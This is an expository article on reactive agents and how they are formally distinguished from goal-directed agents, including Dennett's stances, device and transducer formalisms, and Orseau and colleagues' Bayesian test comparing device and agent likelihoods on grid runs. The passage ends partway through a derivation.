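# Reactive agents: modelling systems that respond to context without goals

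## What is a reactive agent, and what is it contrasted with?

A reactive agent is, roughly, a system that acts by responding to its circumstances rather than by working out what its actions will bring about. Researchers in artificial intelligence usually contrast it with a goal-directed agent, whose actions an observer explains by what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, one robot might drive forward and turn right whenever it meets a wall, while another heads for a charging point, takes a different corridor if someone closes a door in its way, and stops when it arrives. Both are mechanisms, running programs that determine what the wheels do given what the sensors register. The difference between them might lie in how much of the past each robot's movements depend on, in the computation that comes before each movement, or in the kind of description that lets an observer predict the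 robot most easily. People have used "reactive" to describe all three differences.

The contrast goes back at least to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that developed in the 1940s. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) recounts that some writers count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others hold that such machines only behave in some ways as if they were agents. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985) describes a robot controller built in layers, each adding a level of competence, and tested on a simulated robot that wandered around an office. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) then reported real robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices, using parallel modules that each connected sensing directly to action. According to his remarks in *Intelligence without Representation: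 A Historical Perspective*, Brooks rejected explicit goals inside the machine but allowed partial models of the world. The lecture slides *Reactive and Hybrid Architectures* contrast reactive agents with deliberative ones, which hold a symbolic model of the world and use it to make plans, and add hybrids that have a subsystem of each kind.

### The basic vocabulary

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation (for the first robot, whether there is a wall in front) and returns an action (a move in some direction). The history is the record of all observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. With $x$ for observations and $y$ for actions, a policy $\pi$ supplies

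$$\pi(y_t \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t).$$

In most policies of interest, the next action depends on only a small part of this history, called the context. The context might be the current observation together with the last action. When it is only the current observation, the policy is memoryless, and the expression simplifies to $\pi(y_t \mid x_t)$.

Goals enter through a reward function, a rule that scores steps or outcomes. For the second robot it could give 1 for reaching the charging point and 0 for everything else. The value of a policy is the total reward that one can expect from following it, usually with later rewards at a discount:

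$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

A goal-directed agent, in these terms, is one whose actions an observer can derive as good ways of collecting reward.

How hard that is depends on what the agent's sensors provide. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent receives the current state of its task, which determines the probabilities of what follows each action. For example, a robot with an exact position readout and a fixed floor plan gains nothing from remembering where it was a minute ago. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only observations, which may be the same for different states. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* models this with a function *see* from states to percepts. The agent cannot distinguish two different states if $see(s_1) = see(s_2)$. His example is a thermostat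 in a world with two facts, whether the room is warm enough and whether John Major is Prime Minister. There are four states but only two percepts, because the thermostat senses only temperature. The missing information doesn't matter to the thermostat, but it would matter to a robot choosing between two corridors that look alike when only one leads to the charging point.

Most of the artificial agents studied in this framework learn their policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), lists a policy, a reward signal and a value function among the parts of such a system, along with an optional model of the environment. An agent that learns without a model adjusts its policy, or its estimates of how good each action is, directly from the rewards that followed. An agent that learns with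 a model also learns to predict what each action leads to, and can use these predictions to plan. It generates several candidate actions, compares their predicted consequences, and takes the best one. Both kinds of learning can start from the same reward function, so knowing that a system was trained on reward isn't enough to tell whether it plans.

### Agent function and agent program

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, draw a distinction that clears up a good deal of the confusion. The agent function is what the agent does after each sequence of inputs. Formally it is a mapping

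$$f : \mathbf{O}^t \to \mathbf{A}$$

from sequences of percepts up to time $t$ (their word for observations) to actions, and it is entirely abstract. The agent program is the thing that produces those actions. It runs on some piece of hardware, the architecture $M$, and carries an internal state from one step to the next:

$$\langle I_{t+1}, A_t \rangle = M(l, I_t, O_t),$$

where $l$ is the program, $I_t$ its internal state, $O_t$ the latest percept and $A_t$ the action.

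Many programs can implement the same function. The second robot might search a floor plan at every junction, or it might look up the junction in a table that an engineer computed in advance. If the table is right, the two versions drive identically, though the table may have to be enormous. Wooldridge calls two agents behaviourally equivalent with respect to an environment when they produce exactly the same set of possible histories in it. He also points out that any agent that updates a stored state has an equivalent that stores no separate state and maps whole input sequences to actions.

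The equivalence holds only if one ignores the time that computation takes. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, a program that hasn't finished computing outputs a null action, and the agent function includes these null actions. Their example is a chess program that searches the game tree to the end. It would pick the best move in every position but lose every serious game on time, so the function it implements under a tournament clock is far from the best. An architecture can implement only some of the functions that are computable in principle, because an action counts only if it arrives when it is due. This is one reason engineers became interested in agents that don't deliberate.

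Russell and Subramanian also place the utility function, which scores how well things go, outside the agent. It defines the designer's problem. Some designs contain an explicit copy of it, but none has to. Wooldridge describes a good case, due to Luc Steels, of vehicles that gather rock samples on a distant planet and bring them back to a mothership. Each vehicle follows a short list of rules, and a rule higher up overrides those below:

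1. If there is an obstacle, change direction.
2. If carrying samples at the ship, drop them.
3. If carrying samples elsewhere, travel towards the stronger end of the ship's radio signal.
4. If there is a sample here, pick it up.
5. Otherwise, move at random.

The designer wants the vehicles to bring rock back to the ship efficiently, but none of their rules includes that aim, and no vehicle ever compares routes. Anyone watching would still say that the vehicles are collecting rocks, and could predict their behaviour fairly well on that assumption.

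### Physical, design and intentional stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of what such an onlooker is doing in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move, and distinguished three strategies, which he called stances. In the design stance, the opponent works through the program's instructions, assuming that the machine works as its makers intended. In the physical stance, the opponent applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state. This would take far too much work to be a practical way of predicting a chess move, but it is the only stance that can predict a breakdown. In the intentional stance, the opponent ascribes goals and information to the machine, assumes that its design is optimal for those goals, and predicts that it will make the most rational move.

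Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so only the intentional stance worked in practice. He claimed that people can explain and predict such computers by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, not that the computers really have them. He considered the choice of stance pragmatic, since the same person might take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. He also acknowledged that intentional predictions are fragile, because they fail if the design has a weakness or if the person predicting isn't good enough at chess to find the machine's move.

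*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns two of the stances into formal models. A system is a device when described directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent when described by what it optimises. The paper presents the device as the counterpart of the physical stance and leaves out the design stance. The fit is a bit loose, because a table of inputs and outputs omits the circuits or springs that a physical-stance description would include. It also omits what each part is *for*, which the design stance needs. It is probably better to treat a device description as a separate kind, one that describes a regularity in behaviour without assigning it a purpose.

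They discuss three examples, a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer, the first two taken directly from Dennett's later work. Newtonian mechanics directly explains why a thrown stone falls along a parabola. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path rather than another, so the goal adds nothing to the explanation.

A thermostat is a borderline case because it can be described about equally simply as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as having a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). Bennett's unity condition, proposed in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would decide between the two descriptions. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that all these behaviours share and other behaviours lack. Saying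 that the animal is after food unites them. A simple thermostat has one switch and one way of working it, so on Bennett's test the goal seems to add nothing to the description of the mechanism.

The third example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The full program combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. One of the networks, the policy network, gives a probability for each move in a position, and it plays at a high level even without the search. Orseau and colleagues call such a system entirely reactive but still think that it strongly invites the intentional stance. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. But this short description is enough only for an observer who already has the rules of Go and some way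 of finding good moves. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. In their view, whether to call something an agent depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of description.

### Three meanings of "reactive"

The three uses of "reactive" concern the agent function, the agent program, and the descriptions available to an observer. An agent is "memoryless" if its agent function chooses each action from the present observation alone. It is "without planning" if its agent program compares no alternatives before acting. It is "best described as a device" if the description that works best for an observer contains no goal.

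Wooldridge's chapter uses the first two senses and adds another. His "purely reactive" agents, such as a thermostat, have no memory. His "reactive architectures" map situations directly to actions, and they include Brooks's robots, whose modules were finite state machines. A finite state machine carries a state from one step to the next, so a robot with a reactive architecture needn't be purely reactive. He also uses "reactivity" to mean responding to changes in good time. He wants every intelligent agent to do this as well as pursue goals, so this sense doesn't contrast with goal-directedness.

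The robot that turns right at walls is a device with a memory. In the version of Orseau and colleagues it lives on a grid and its actions are up, down, left and right. Its observation is the kind of cell it faces, where "facing" means the direction of its last move. A wall in front calls for a move to the right if the last move was up, and for a move down if the last move was right. The same observation leads to different actions, so the policy isn't memoryless. But the robot compares no alternatives, and while it is tempting to say that it wants to avoid walls, Orseau and colleagues find that the temptation fades once one has the rule. (Memorylessness also depends on what counts as the observation. Give this robot a compass that registers its heading, and it drives exactly as before with a memoryless policy.)

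A chess program can show the opposite combination, planning without memory. Suppose it receives only the present position, searches the possible continuations, plays a move and then wipes its working memory. If one move counts as one step, its policy is memoryless, even though it chooses every move by planning. AlphaGo's policy network separates planning from goal-directedness, since it runs no search over moves but the most useful short description of it is a goal. The lack of an outer search procedure doesn't rule out something like a search inside a trained network's layers, and whether one happens there is an empirical question.

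| System | Acts on the present observation alone | Compares alternatives before acting | Description that works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Rule or goal, about equally |
| Robot that turns right at walls | No, it also needs its last move | No | Rule |
| Chess program that searches afresh each move | Yes | Yes | Goal |
| AlphaGo's policy network, without search | Yes, if its whole input counts as the observation | No explicit search | Goal |

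The robot that heads for the charging point has no row because its behaviour in the corridor doesn't show which row it belongs in. It could be searching a floor plan, looking up its moves in a stored table, or following a radio signal from the charger, much as Steels's vehicles follow the signal from their ship. Its detour around the closed door is good evidence that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is heading for the charger. To find out whether it planned the detour, an engineer would have to look at the program, or at least test the robot in situations where a table or a signal-following rule would fail.

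## How is a reactive device written as a mapping from context to action?

Orseau and colleagues define a device as a function from histories to action probabilities:

$$d : (\mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y})^* \to \Delta \mathcal{Y}.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible observations and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of possible actions. The star stands for sequences of any finite length, and $\Delta\mathcal{Y}$ for the set of probability distributions over actions. Anyone who has the function and a record of what has happened so far can look up how likely each next action is. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole run gives the probability that the device would have produced exactly those actions, given those observations:

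$$d(y_{1:T} \mid x_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} d(y_t \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t).$$

A goal-directed agent's policy, like a device, is a function from histories to action probabilities. The difference is in how we specify the function. For a device, we write down the function itself, perhaps as a table. For an agent, we write down a reward function, a model of the environment and a small probability of error, then compute the policy from them. The robot that heads for the charging point can therefore be described as a device whatever its program looks like, even if the description is just a list of the turns it makes at every junction.

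The definition alone excludes very little. A function could have a separate entry for every history, and since a history gets longer at each step, a run would never use the same entry twice. A device description becomes useful when the context is small enough that many histories share an entry.

### From no context to the whole history

Some devices ignore context and draw every action from the same distribution, like a machine that always moves left or one that rolls a die at each step. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, call these systems i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Under a memoryless policy, such as a thermostat's, the action depends only on the current observation, with one entry for "too cold" and another for "warm enough".

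A device can also respond to a window of recent observations and actions. In *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026), an $m$-step policy chooses its action from at most the last $m$ observations and the actions between them, so a memoryless policy is the case $m = 1$. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this frame stacking, according to *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024). The robot that turns right at walls uses its current observation and its last action, so it needs a two-step window, although it ignores the earlier observation in that window.

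Windows grow quickly and still lose old information. Suppose a sign at the entrance to a building shows a robot which way to turn at the end of a 50-step corridor. By the time the robot gets there, a 20-step window no longer includes the sign, even though the robot only had to retain one bit.

A finite-state controller deals with this better. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, defines one by a set $M$ of memory states, a rule for choosing the initial one, and two functions:

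$$\phi : M \times \mathcal{X} \to M, \qquad \eta : M \to \mathcal{Y}.$$

The controller uses each new observation to update its memory state, by $\phi$, and then chooses its action from the memory state alone, by $\eta$, so the memory state is its context. The robot in the corridor needs no more than five memory states: one for walking before it has seen the sign, two for walking on with a left or a right turn to come, and two for making the turn. The controllers in *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) replace the fixed choices with three probability distributions, over the initial memory state, the action in each memory state, and the next memory state after each observation. A controller with one memory state per window can run any window policy, but the corridor example shows that some controllers have no equivalent window policy.

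The context can be as large as the agent's whole history, which Hauskrecht calls the complete information state when it includes the agent's initial beliefs. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that no finite controller can retain all of this, because it would need infinitely many memory states. A common way to compress the history is a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state of the task given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Hauskrecht notes that in the standard POMDP model the belief state preserves everything that matters for choosing well. Computing it requires a model of the environment, so a mapping from belief states to actions relies on one too, but the mapping is still a device because no part of it is a goal.

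The table counts the contexts for a robot with 6 possible observations and 4 possible actions.

| What the next action depends on | Number of contexts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Current observation | 6 |
| Current observation and last action | 24 |
| Last 2 observations and the action between them | 144 |
| Last 3 observations and the 2 actions between them | 3,456 |
| Memory state of a controller | However many memory states it has |
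| Whole history | No limit |

### Transducers

McGregor and colleagues use a single object, the transducer, to cover the entire scale. A transducer is the input-output behaviour of a system, without reference to what is inside it. It consists of a probability distribution $p$ over the next output and a function $t$ that takes that output and the input that follows it, and returns another transducer. So $t(x, y)$ is the behaviour that remains once the system has done $y$ and received $x$. The definition looks circular because it specifies an endless behaviour by its next step and the behaviour that follows.

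There is an equivalent definition without the apparent circle. For every $n$, it gives the probability of each sequence of $n + 1$ outputs, for each sequence of $n$ inputs, with the condition that

$$\sum_{y_{n+1}} p_{n+1}(y_0, \ldots, y_{n+1} \,\|\, x_1, \ldots, x_{n+1}) = p_n(y_0, \ldots, y_n \,\|\, x_1, \ldots, x_n).$$

In words, an input can't change the probabilities of earlier outputs. Other researchers have used the same object under names such as "chronological distributions" and "controlled stochastic processes", and McGregor and colleagues don't claim that it is new. They gave it a new name to emphasize the step from one transducer to the next.

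Smaller contexts then correspond to smaller classes of transducers. A machine with $n + 1$ memory states can produce every transducer that a machine with $n$ can, and a machine with one memory state can produce only the i.i.d. ones. A transducer gives its first output before it receives any input, and each output depends on memory alone. A thermostat therefore needs two memory states in their formalism, one for each reading it might just have received, even though its policy is memoryless in the sense used here.

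Comparing the behaviour that remains after different contexts can also show that a context is larger than necessary. The robot that turns right at walls has 24 contexts, but its future depends only on which of four moves it makes next, because that move becomes its last action and the rest follows from there. "Wall in front after moving up" and "empty cell in front after moving right" both lead to a move to the right, so the robot is the same transducer from then on in either case. Four memory states are therefore enough for this robot.

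Hidden randomness has the opposite effect. Suppose a machine switches at random between two memory states, and its outputs only partly reveal these switches. McGregor and colleagues convert such a machine into one that behaves the same way but whose states are probability distributions over the original memory states, updated by Bayes' rule after each step. There can be infinitely many of these distributions, so an observer may need a very simple machine's entire history to predict it as well as possible.

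### The wall-follower as a table

The grid in the experiments of Orseau and colleagues has walls, empty cells and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. Six kinds of cell to face and four last moves make the 24 contexts, and a deterministic device assigns one move to each. The example that the paper prints in full turns left at walls, so it is the mirror image of the right-turning robot. Both fit in a few lines, because they treat balloons as empty cells:

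| Last move | Wall in front (printed example) | Wall in front (right-turning robot) | Anything else in front (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Left | Right | Up |
| Right | Up | Down | Right |
| Down | Right | Left | Down |
| Left | Down | Up | Left |

With four possible moves in each of 24 contexts, there are $4^{24}$ deterministic tables, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, so specifying one takes 48 bits. Hardly any look like a rule a person would think of. In most, the response to a red balloon after a move left is unrelated to the response to a blue balloon, or to the same red balloon after a move up.

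These tables leave out the device's position. Two junctions that look the same from the direction in which the device arrives are the same context, so a deterministic table can't map one to a left turn and the other to a right turn. A table therefore usually won't exactly fit a route through corridors to one particular balloon, although it might fit part of the route rather well.

### Noise, and the probability of a run

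A deterministic table gives probability 0 to any run that departs from it even once. If a robot moved right on one visit to a context and up on the next, none of the $4^{24}$ tables could have produced the run. Orseau and colleagues therefore introduce noise by describing a device that follows its table with probability $1 - \epsilon$ and otherwise does something else. The model they compute is more permissive, since it gives every context its own probability vector, with an entry for each action. This allows for a device that behaves consistently at walls but varies between two moves in front of an empty cell.

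Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reused the idea in a narrower form. They describe a device as a "stochastic, tabular policy" and apply one noise level to the whole table, so a robot that is reliable in most contexts and erratic in one would get an intermediate noise level. According to their appendix, the device's only input is the type of cell it faces (empty, wall, start or goal). Read literally, this allows four contexts and 256 deterministic tables, none of which could follow a wall. However, they also write that they follow the method of Orseau and colleagues, whose contexts include the last action.

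An observer doesn't know the probabilities in advance. The usual solution is a mixture, a weighted average of the predictions of all the candidate devices:

$$M_d(y_{1:T} \mid x_{1:T}) = \sum_{d} w_d \, d(y_{1:T} \mid x_{1:T}), \qquad \sum_d w_d = 1.$$

Probability vectors form a continuum, so in this case the sum becomes an integral. Take one context, which the device has visited $T$ times, choosing action $i$ on $T_i$ of those visits. If the probabilities were $p_1, \ldots, p_A$, then the actions it took in this context would have probability $p_1^{T_1} \cdots p_A^{T_A}$. With only two actions, averaging this over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives

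$$\int_0^1 p^{T_1} (1-p)^{T_2} \, dp = \frac{T_1! \, T_2!}{(T+1)!}.$$

With $A$ actions, the same kind of integral over all vectors that sum to 1 gives $\prod_i T_i! \, / \, (T + A - 1)!$. The set of such vectors has volume $1/(A-1)!$, so a uniform density over it has to equal $(A-1)!$ for the total to be 1. That supplies the remaining factor:

$$M_c = (A-1)! \, \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{A} T_i!}{(T + A - 1)!}.$$

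The likelihood of the whole run is the product of $M_c$ over all contexts. A context the device never visited contributes a factor of 1, so unused parts of the table do not change the likelihood.

For example, suppose that $A = 4$ and a device visits one context 10 times, always taking the same action. Then

$$M_c = \frac{3! \cdot 10!}{13!} = \frac{6}{11 \cdot 12 \cdot 13} = \frac{1}{286}.$$

The negative log likelihood, which measures how surprising the actions are, is $\ln 286 \approx 5.66$ nats. It would be $10 \ln 4 \approx 13.86$ nats for an observer who gave every action probability 1/4 throughout. The difference comes from learning, because the formula is equivalent to predicting action $i$ with probability $(T_i + 1)/(T + 4)$ at each visit, using the counts so far. The device's repeated action thus has probability 1/4 on the first visit, 2/5 on the second, 3/6 on the third, and 10/13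 on the tenth.

The same formula applies when the device is less consistent over its 10 visits:

| How often it took each of the 4 actions | Surprise under the device mixture (nats) | Surprise under uniform guessing (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 5.66 | 13.86 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 7.96 | 13.86 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 11.19 | 13.86 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 15.79 | 13.86 |

One slip adds about 2.3 nats to the loss, whereas it would have ruled out every deterministic table. However, estimating probabilities does worse than uniform guessing if there is no pattern to find, as the last row shows.

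Orseau and colleagues ran this case on the grid, with a system that chose among its moves uniformly at random for 100 steps. They list how often it took each action in each of 8 contexts, covering 99 actions rather than 100, presumably because there was no last action before the first step. In one context, a wall after a move up, the system happened to go right all four times. This looks like a rule, and the device mixture's loss there is only 3.56 nats, against 5.55 for uniform guessing. In most of the other contexts, the mixture does slightly worse than uniform guessing. Putting all the counts into the formula gives a total loss of 141.64 nats, exactly the value in the paper, against 137.24 for uniform guessing. The mixture's loss is about 4.4 nats higher because it makes eight separate estimates from behaviour that has no pattern.

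These predictions depend on every earlier visit, even though each device in the mixture depends only on the current context. More generally, McGregor and colleagues show that a mixture of transducers is itself a transducer, whose weights change by Bayes' rule with every output. For example, if someone picks a biased coin at random and flips it repeatedly, the flips of each possible coin are i.i.d., but a good prediction of the next flip still uses all the earlier ones.

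### Weighing all computable devices

Uniform weights make the wall-follower no more plausible than a table filled in at random. They also limit the observer to one small class of devices. Orseau and colleagues offer a much broader alternative, based on Ray Solomonoff's work from the 1960s, which includes every device that a computer program could implement. A program of $\ell_d$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell_d}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. A rule such as "turn right at walls, otherwise carry on" can then get more weight than an arbitrary table if the rule is shorter in the chosen programming language.

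This mixture always assigns a run at least $2^{-\ell_d}$ times the probability that the true device assigns it. If the true device is a 200-bit program, then however long the run, the mixture's total surprise is at most 200 bits more than that of an observer who knew the device from the start. But nobody can compute the mixture exactly.

Devices are also hard to tell from agents because a device can itself plan for a goal. A program that reads in a goal, plans for it and outputs the resulting actions has some fixed length $K$. Orseau and colleagues call it an "interpreter" for agents. Any agent whose goal takes $\ell$ bits to write down can therefore be written as a device of roughly $K + \ell$ bits. The device description can trail the agent description by only about $K$ bits, even after a million steps of flawless goal-seeking. The length prior gives no reason to exclude such a program,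 because it ignores how long a program takes to run.

This is why they suggest Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which also counts running time. Roughly, a program loses half its weight each time its running time doubles. A short program that searches a large floor plan at every junction then gets a low weight as a device description. The speed prior is also computable. But it can favour agents too much, because it penalizes the computation in device descriptions but not the planning in agent models. If every device also has some description as an agent, then everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues propose to correct for this by penalizing agents too, for example by giving a goal of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. They don't derive the factor of 2, and it is hard to see what would justify it.

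They used neither prior in their experiments. The 24-context tables avoid the interpreter problem because a table that small, with no access to the device's position, cannot encode a planner. The experiments therefore measured how well behaviour fits one deliberately weak class of devices. An observer who also knew of wall-followers with a map or a counter would assign different probabilities, which is consistent with the authors' view that the answer is relative to the observer.

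### How far does behaviour depend on context?

Two devices with the same 24 contexts can differ greatly in how much use they make of them. The mutual information between context and action measures this. For contexts $c$ that occur with probability $P(c)$, it is

$$I(C; Y) = \sum_{c} P(c) \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid c) \log_2 \frac{\pi(y \mid c)}{P(y)}, \qquad P(y) = \sum_c P(c) \, \pi(y \mid c).$$

The fraction compares how likely an action is in this context with how likely it is overall. For a device that always responds the same way, the fraction is 1 in every context and the score is 0 bits. If four contexts are equally frequent and each has its own response, every response has probability 1 in its context and 1/4 overall, so the score is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of the four contexts share a response, the score falls to 1.5 bits. If each context has its own response but the device gives it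 only 90% of the time, and otherwise gives one of the other three with equal probability, the score is about 1.37 bits.

A device that acts at random with fixed probabilities also scores 0, so a low score can mean either a rigid device or an erratic one. The score also differs from the size of the table. Liu and Gershman (2025) note in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* that the score can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions. With four moves, the limit is 2 bits per step, while a full deterministic table for 24 contexts takes 48 bits to write down.

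The measure can also show how much each part of the context matters. Suppose the right-turning robot walks around a square room, spends equal time on each side, and meets a wall on one step in ten. Its context determines its move, and all four moves are equally common, so it scores the full 2 bits. An observer who knows only the robot's last move can predict the next one 90% of the time, so the last move accounts for about 1.53 bits. The cell in front adds the other 0.47 bits.

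Psychologists use this measure for people. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, call it policy complexity, with the state of the task as the context. They treat a policy as a communication channel from states to actions, and a person's limited memory as a limit on the channel's capacity. If $Q(s, a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, the best policy within the limit is

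$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left[\beta \, Q(s, a) + \log P^*(a)\right],$$

where $P^*(a)$ is how often the policy takes the action overall. When capacity is small, $\beta$ is close to 0 and the person mostly repeats whatever they do most often. As capacity grows, the state has more influence.

This predicts a particular pattern of mistakes. In a task with three pictures and three keys, where one key is correct for two of the pictures, someone short of capacity should press that key too often for the third. The standard model of noisy choice predicts instead that errors on the third picture would divide evenly between the two wrong keys. Lai and Gershman tested 200 people online with tasks of this kind. Participants favoured frequently used keys, especially when pictures shared a correct key, and time pressure made their policies simpler still. Models with no penalty for complexity couldn't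 reproduce these results. Even people who are clearly trying to earn a reward seem to become less sensitive to context when sensitivity is demanding.

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, built the same cost into a learning algorithm. At every step, the algorithm subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to $\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log p(a)$, where $p(a)$ tracks how often the learner has taken that action recently. They trained it to cross two small grids, one with holes in the ice and one along the edge of a cliff. A heavier penalty led to simpler policies that received less reward but were also less fragile. When Wu and Sims moved the hazards, the simpler policies lost less of their reward at first, though they ended up with lower returns. The model also treats the information cost of acting in a given state as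 thinking time. As the penalty rose, decisions became fast and nearly automatic across most of the grid, and stayed slow mainly near the holes, near the goal and on the narrow path above the cliff.

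## Can behaviour alone show whether a system is a device or an agent?

Suppose one robot searches a floor plan at each junction and another looks up the same turns in a table. An observer couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour unless one took longer to decide. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the same point about agency in general, and adds that circumstances can prevent a system from doing what it otherwise would. Behaviour therefore can't show whether a system plans, but it can show which kind of description predicts the system better. Orseau and colleagues designed a test to measure this.

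Their test has four steps:

1. Compute the probability $M_d$ that the mixture of devices assigns to the observed actions.
2. For each candidate goal, work out which actions were best at every point of the run, and how probable the observed actions would be for an imperfect agent with that goal.
3. Average these probabilities over the goals to get $M_g$, the probability of the run under the mixture of agents.
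4. Give "device" and "agent" a prior probability of 1/2 each and apply Bayes' rule.

The equal priors cancel, which leaves

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{run}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}.$$

Negative log likelihoods are easier to compare. If the run's negative log likelihood is $L_d$ nats under the device mixture and $L_g$ nats under the agent mixture, the odds in favour of "agent" are $e^{L_d - L_g}$ to 1. A difference of 3 nats gives odds of about 20 to 1, and 7 nats gives about 1,100 to 1.

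### The likelihood of a run for an agent

In the grid experiments, the only goals are the four balloons. An agent with the red balloon as its goal gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else. The observer knows the map, so they can solve the MDP for each balloon, with the system's row and column as the state. The solution gives the set $\mathcal{Y}^*_t$ of best actions at step $t$. Since later rewards count for less, the best actions are those that start a shortest route to the balloon, and there is sometimes more than one.

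The agents are ε-greedy. With probability $1 - \epsilon$ the agent takes one of the best actions, choosing evenly among them, and otherwise it takes one of the remaining actions, again choosing evenly. (In the usual version of ε-greedy, the random choice can also land on a best action. Orseau and colleagues changed this to make the next step easier.)

The observer doesn't know $\epsilon$, so they average over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose the system took a best action on $T^+$ of its $T$ steps and some other action on the remaining $T^-$. With $A$ possible actions, the likelihood for goal $u$ is

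$$\pi_u = \left(\prod_{\text{best}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}^*_t|}\right) \left(\prod_{\text{other}} \frac{1}{A - |\mathcal{Y}^*_t|}\right) \int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^{T^+} \epsilon^{T^-} \, d\epsilon.$$

The first product runs over the steps with a best action and the second over the other steps. The integral is the same as for a device with two actions, so it equals $T^+! \, T^-! \, / \, (T+1)!$.

If every step had only one best action and the system always took it, then both products are 1 and $T^- = 0$, so

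$$\pi_u = \int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^T \, d\epsilon = \left[-\frac{(1-\epsilon)^{T+1}}{T+1}\right]_0^1 = \frac{1}{T+1}.$$

The total log loss on a flawless run of $T$ steps is therefore $\ln(T+1)$ nats, which grows very slowly. It is 3.0 nats for 20 steps and 4.6 for 100 steps, compared with 27.7 and 138.6 for an observer who guesses uniformly among four moves.

Mistakes are more expensive. For a 20-step run with four possible moves and one best move at each step, the costs are:

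| Steps on which the system took the best move | Surprise under the agent model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 3.0 |
| 19 of 20 | 7.1 |
| 15 of 20 | 18.2 |
| 10 of 20 | 26.2 |
| 5 of 20 | 29.2 |

Uniform guessing has a loss of 27.7 nats, so the agent model still does slightly better than guessing when half the moves are wrong. The last row is what random moves would produce on average, and there the model does worse than guessing.

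Two more penalties apply on the grid. Each time two moves are equally good, the agent's choice adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats because the goal doesn't determine which one it takes. Averaging over four goals adds at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats, since the right goal has a weight of 1/4.

### Six runs on the grid

The simulator lets an experimenter steer the system along any sequence of moves, so there needn't be a program with a goal, or a table, behind a run. Orseau and colleagues report these negative log likelihoods:

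| Run | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by 19.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by 6.9 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by 11.5 |
| Turning right at walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by 25.5 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, by 34.2 |
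| Random moves, for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by 2.5 |

(For the wall-follower, the posterior in the paper implies a difference of about 17 nats, which doesn't match the likelihoods next to it. The device description wins easily either way.)

The 66-step run is the most interesting success because it shows that a goal can help predict a system even when the system isn't good at pursuing it. One move can bring the system at most one cell closer to the balloon, so at least 15 of the 66 moves were not best moves. The agent description still predicts the run better than the device description because the blue balloon is hard to reach. Uniform guessing would give a log loss of 91.5 nats over the 66 steps. The device mixture reduces this by about 8 nats by using local regularities, and the agent mixture reduces it by about 19 because the run ends at a balloon.

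The run with two balloons needs a different agent model. People often change goals halfway, as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had pointed out in work on how humans infer each other's goals. So Orseau and colleagues let the agent redraw its goal at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. The chance that it never does so in $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{3}{4} \cdots \frac{T}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+1},$$

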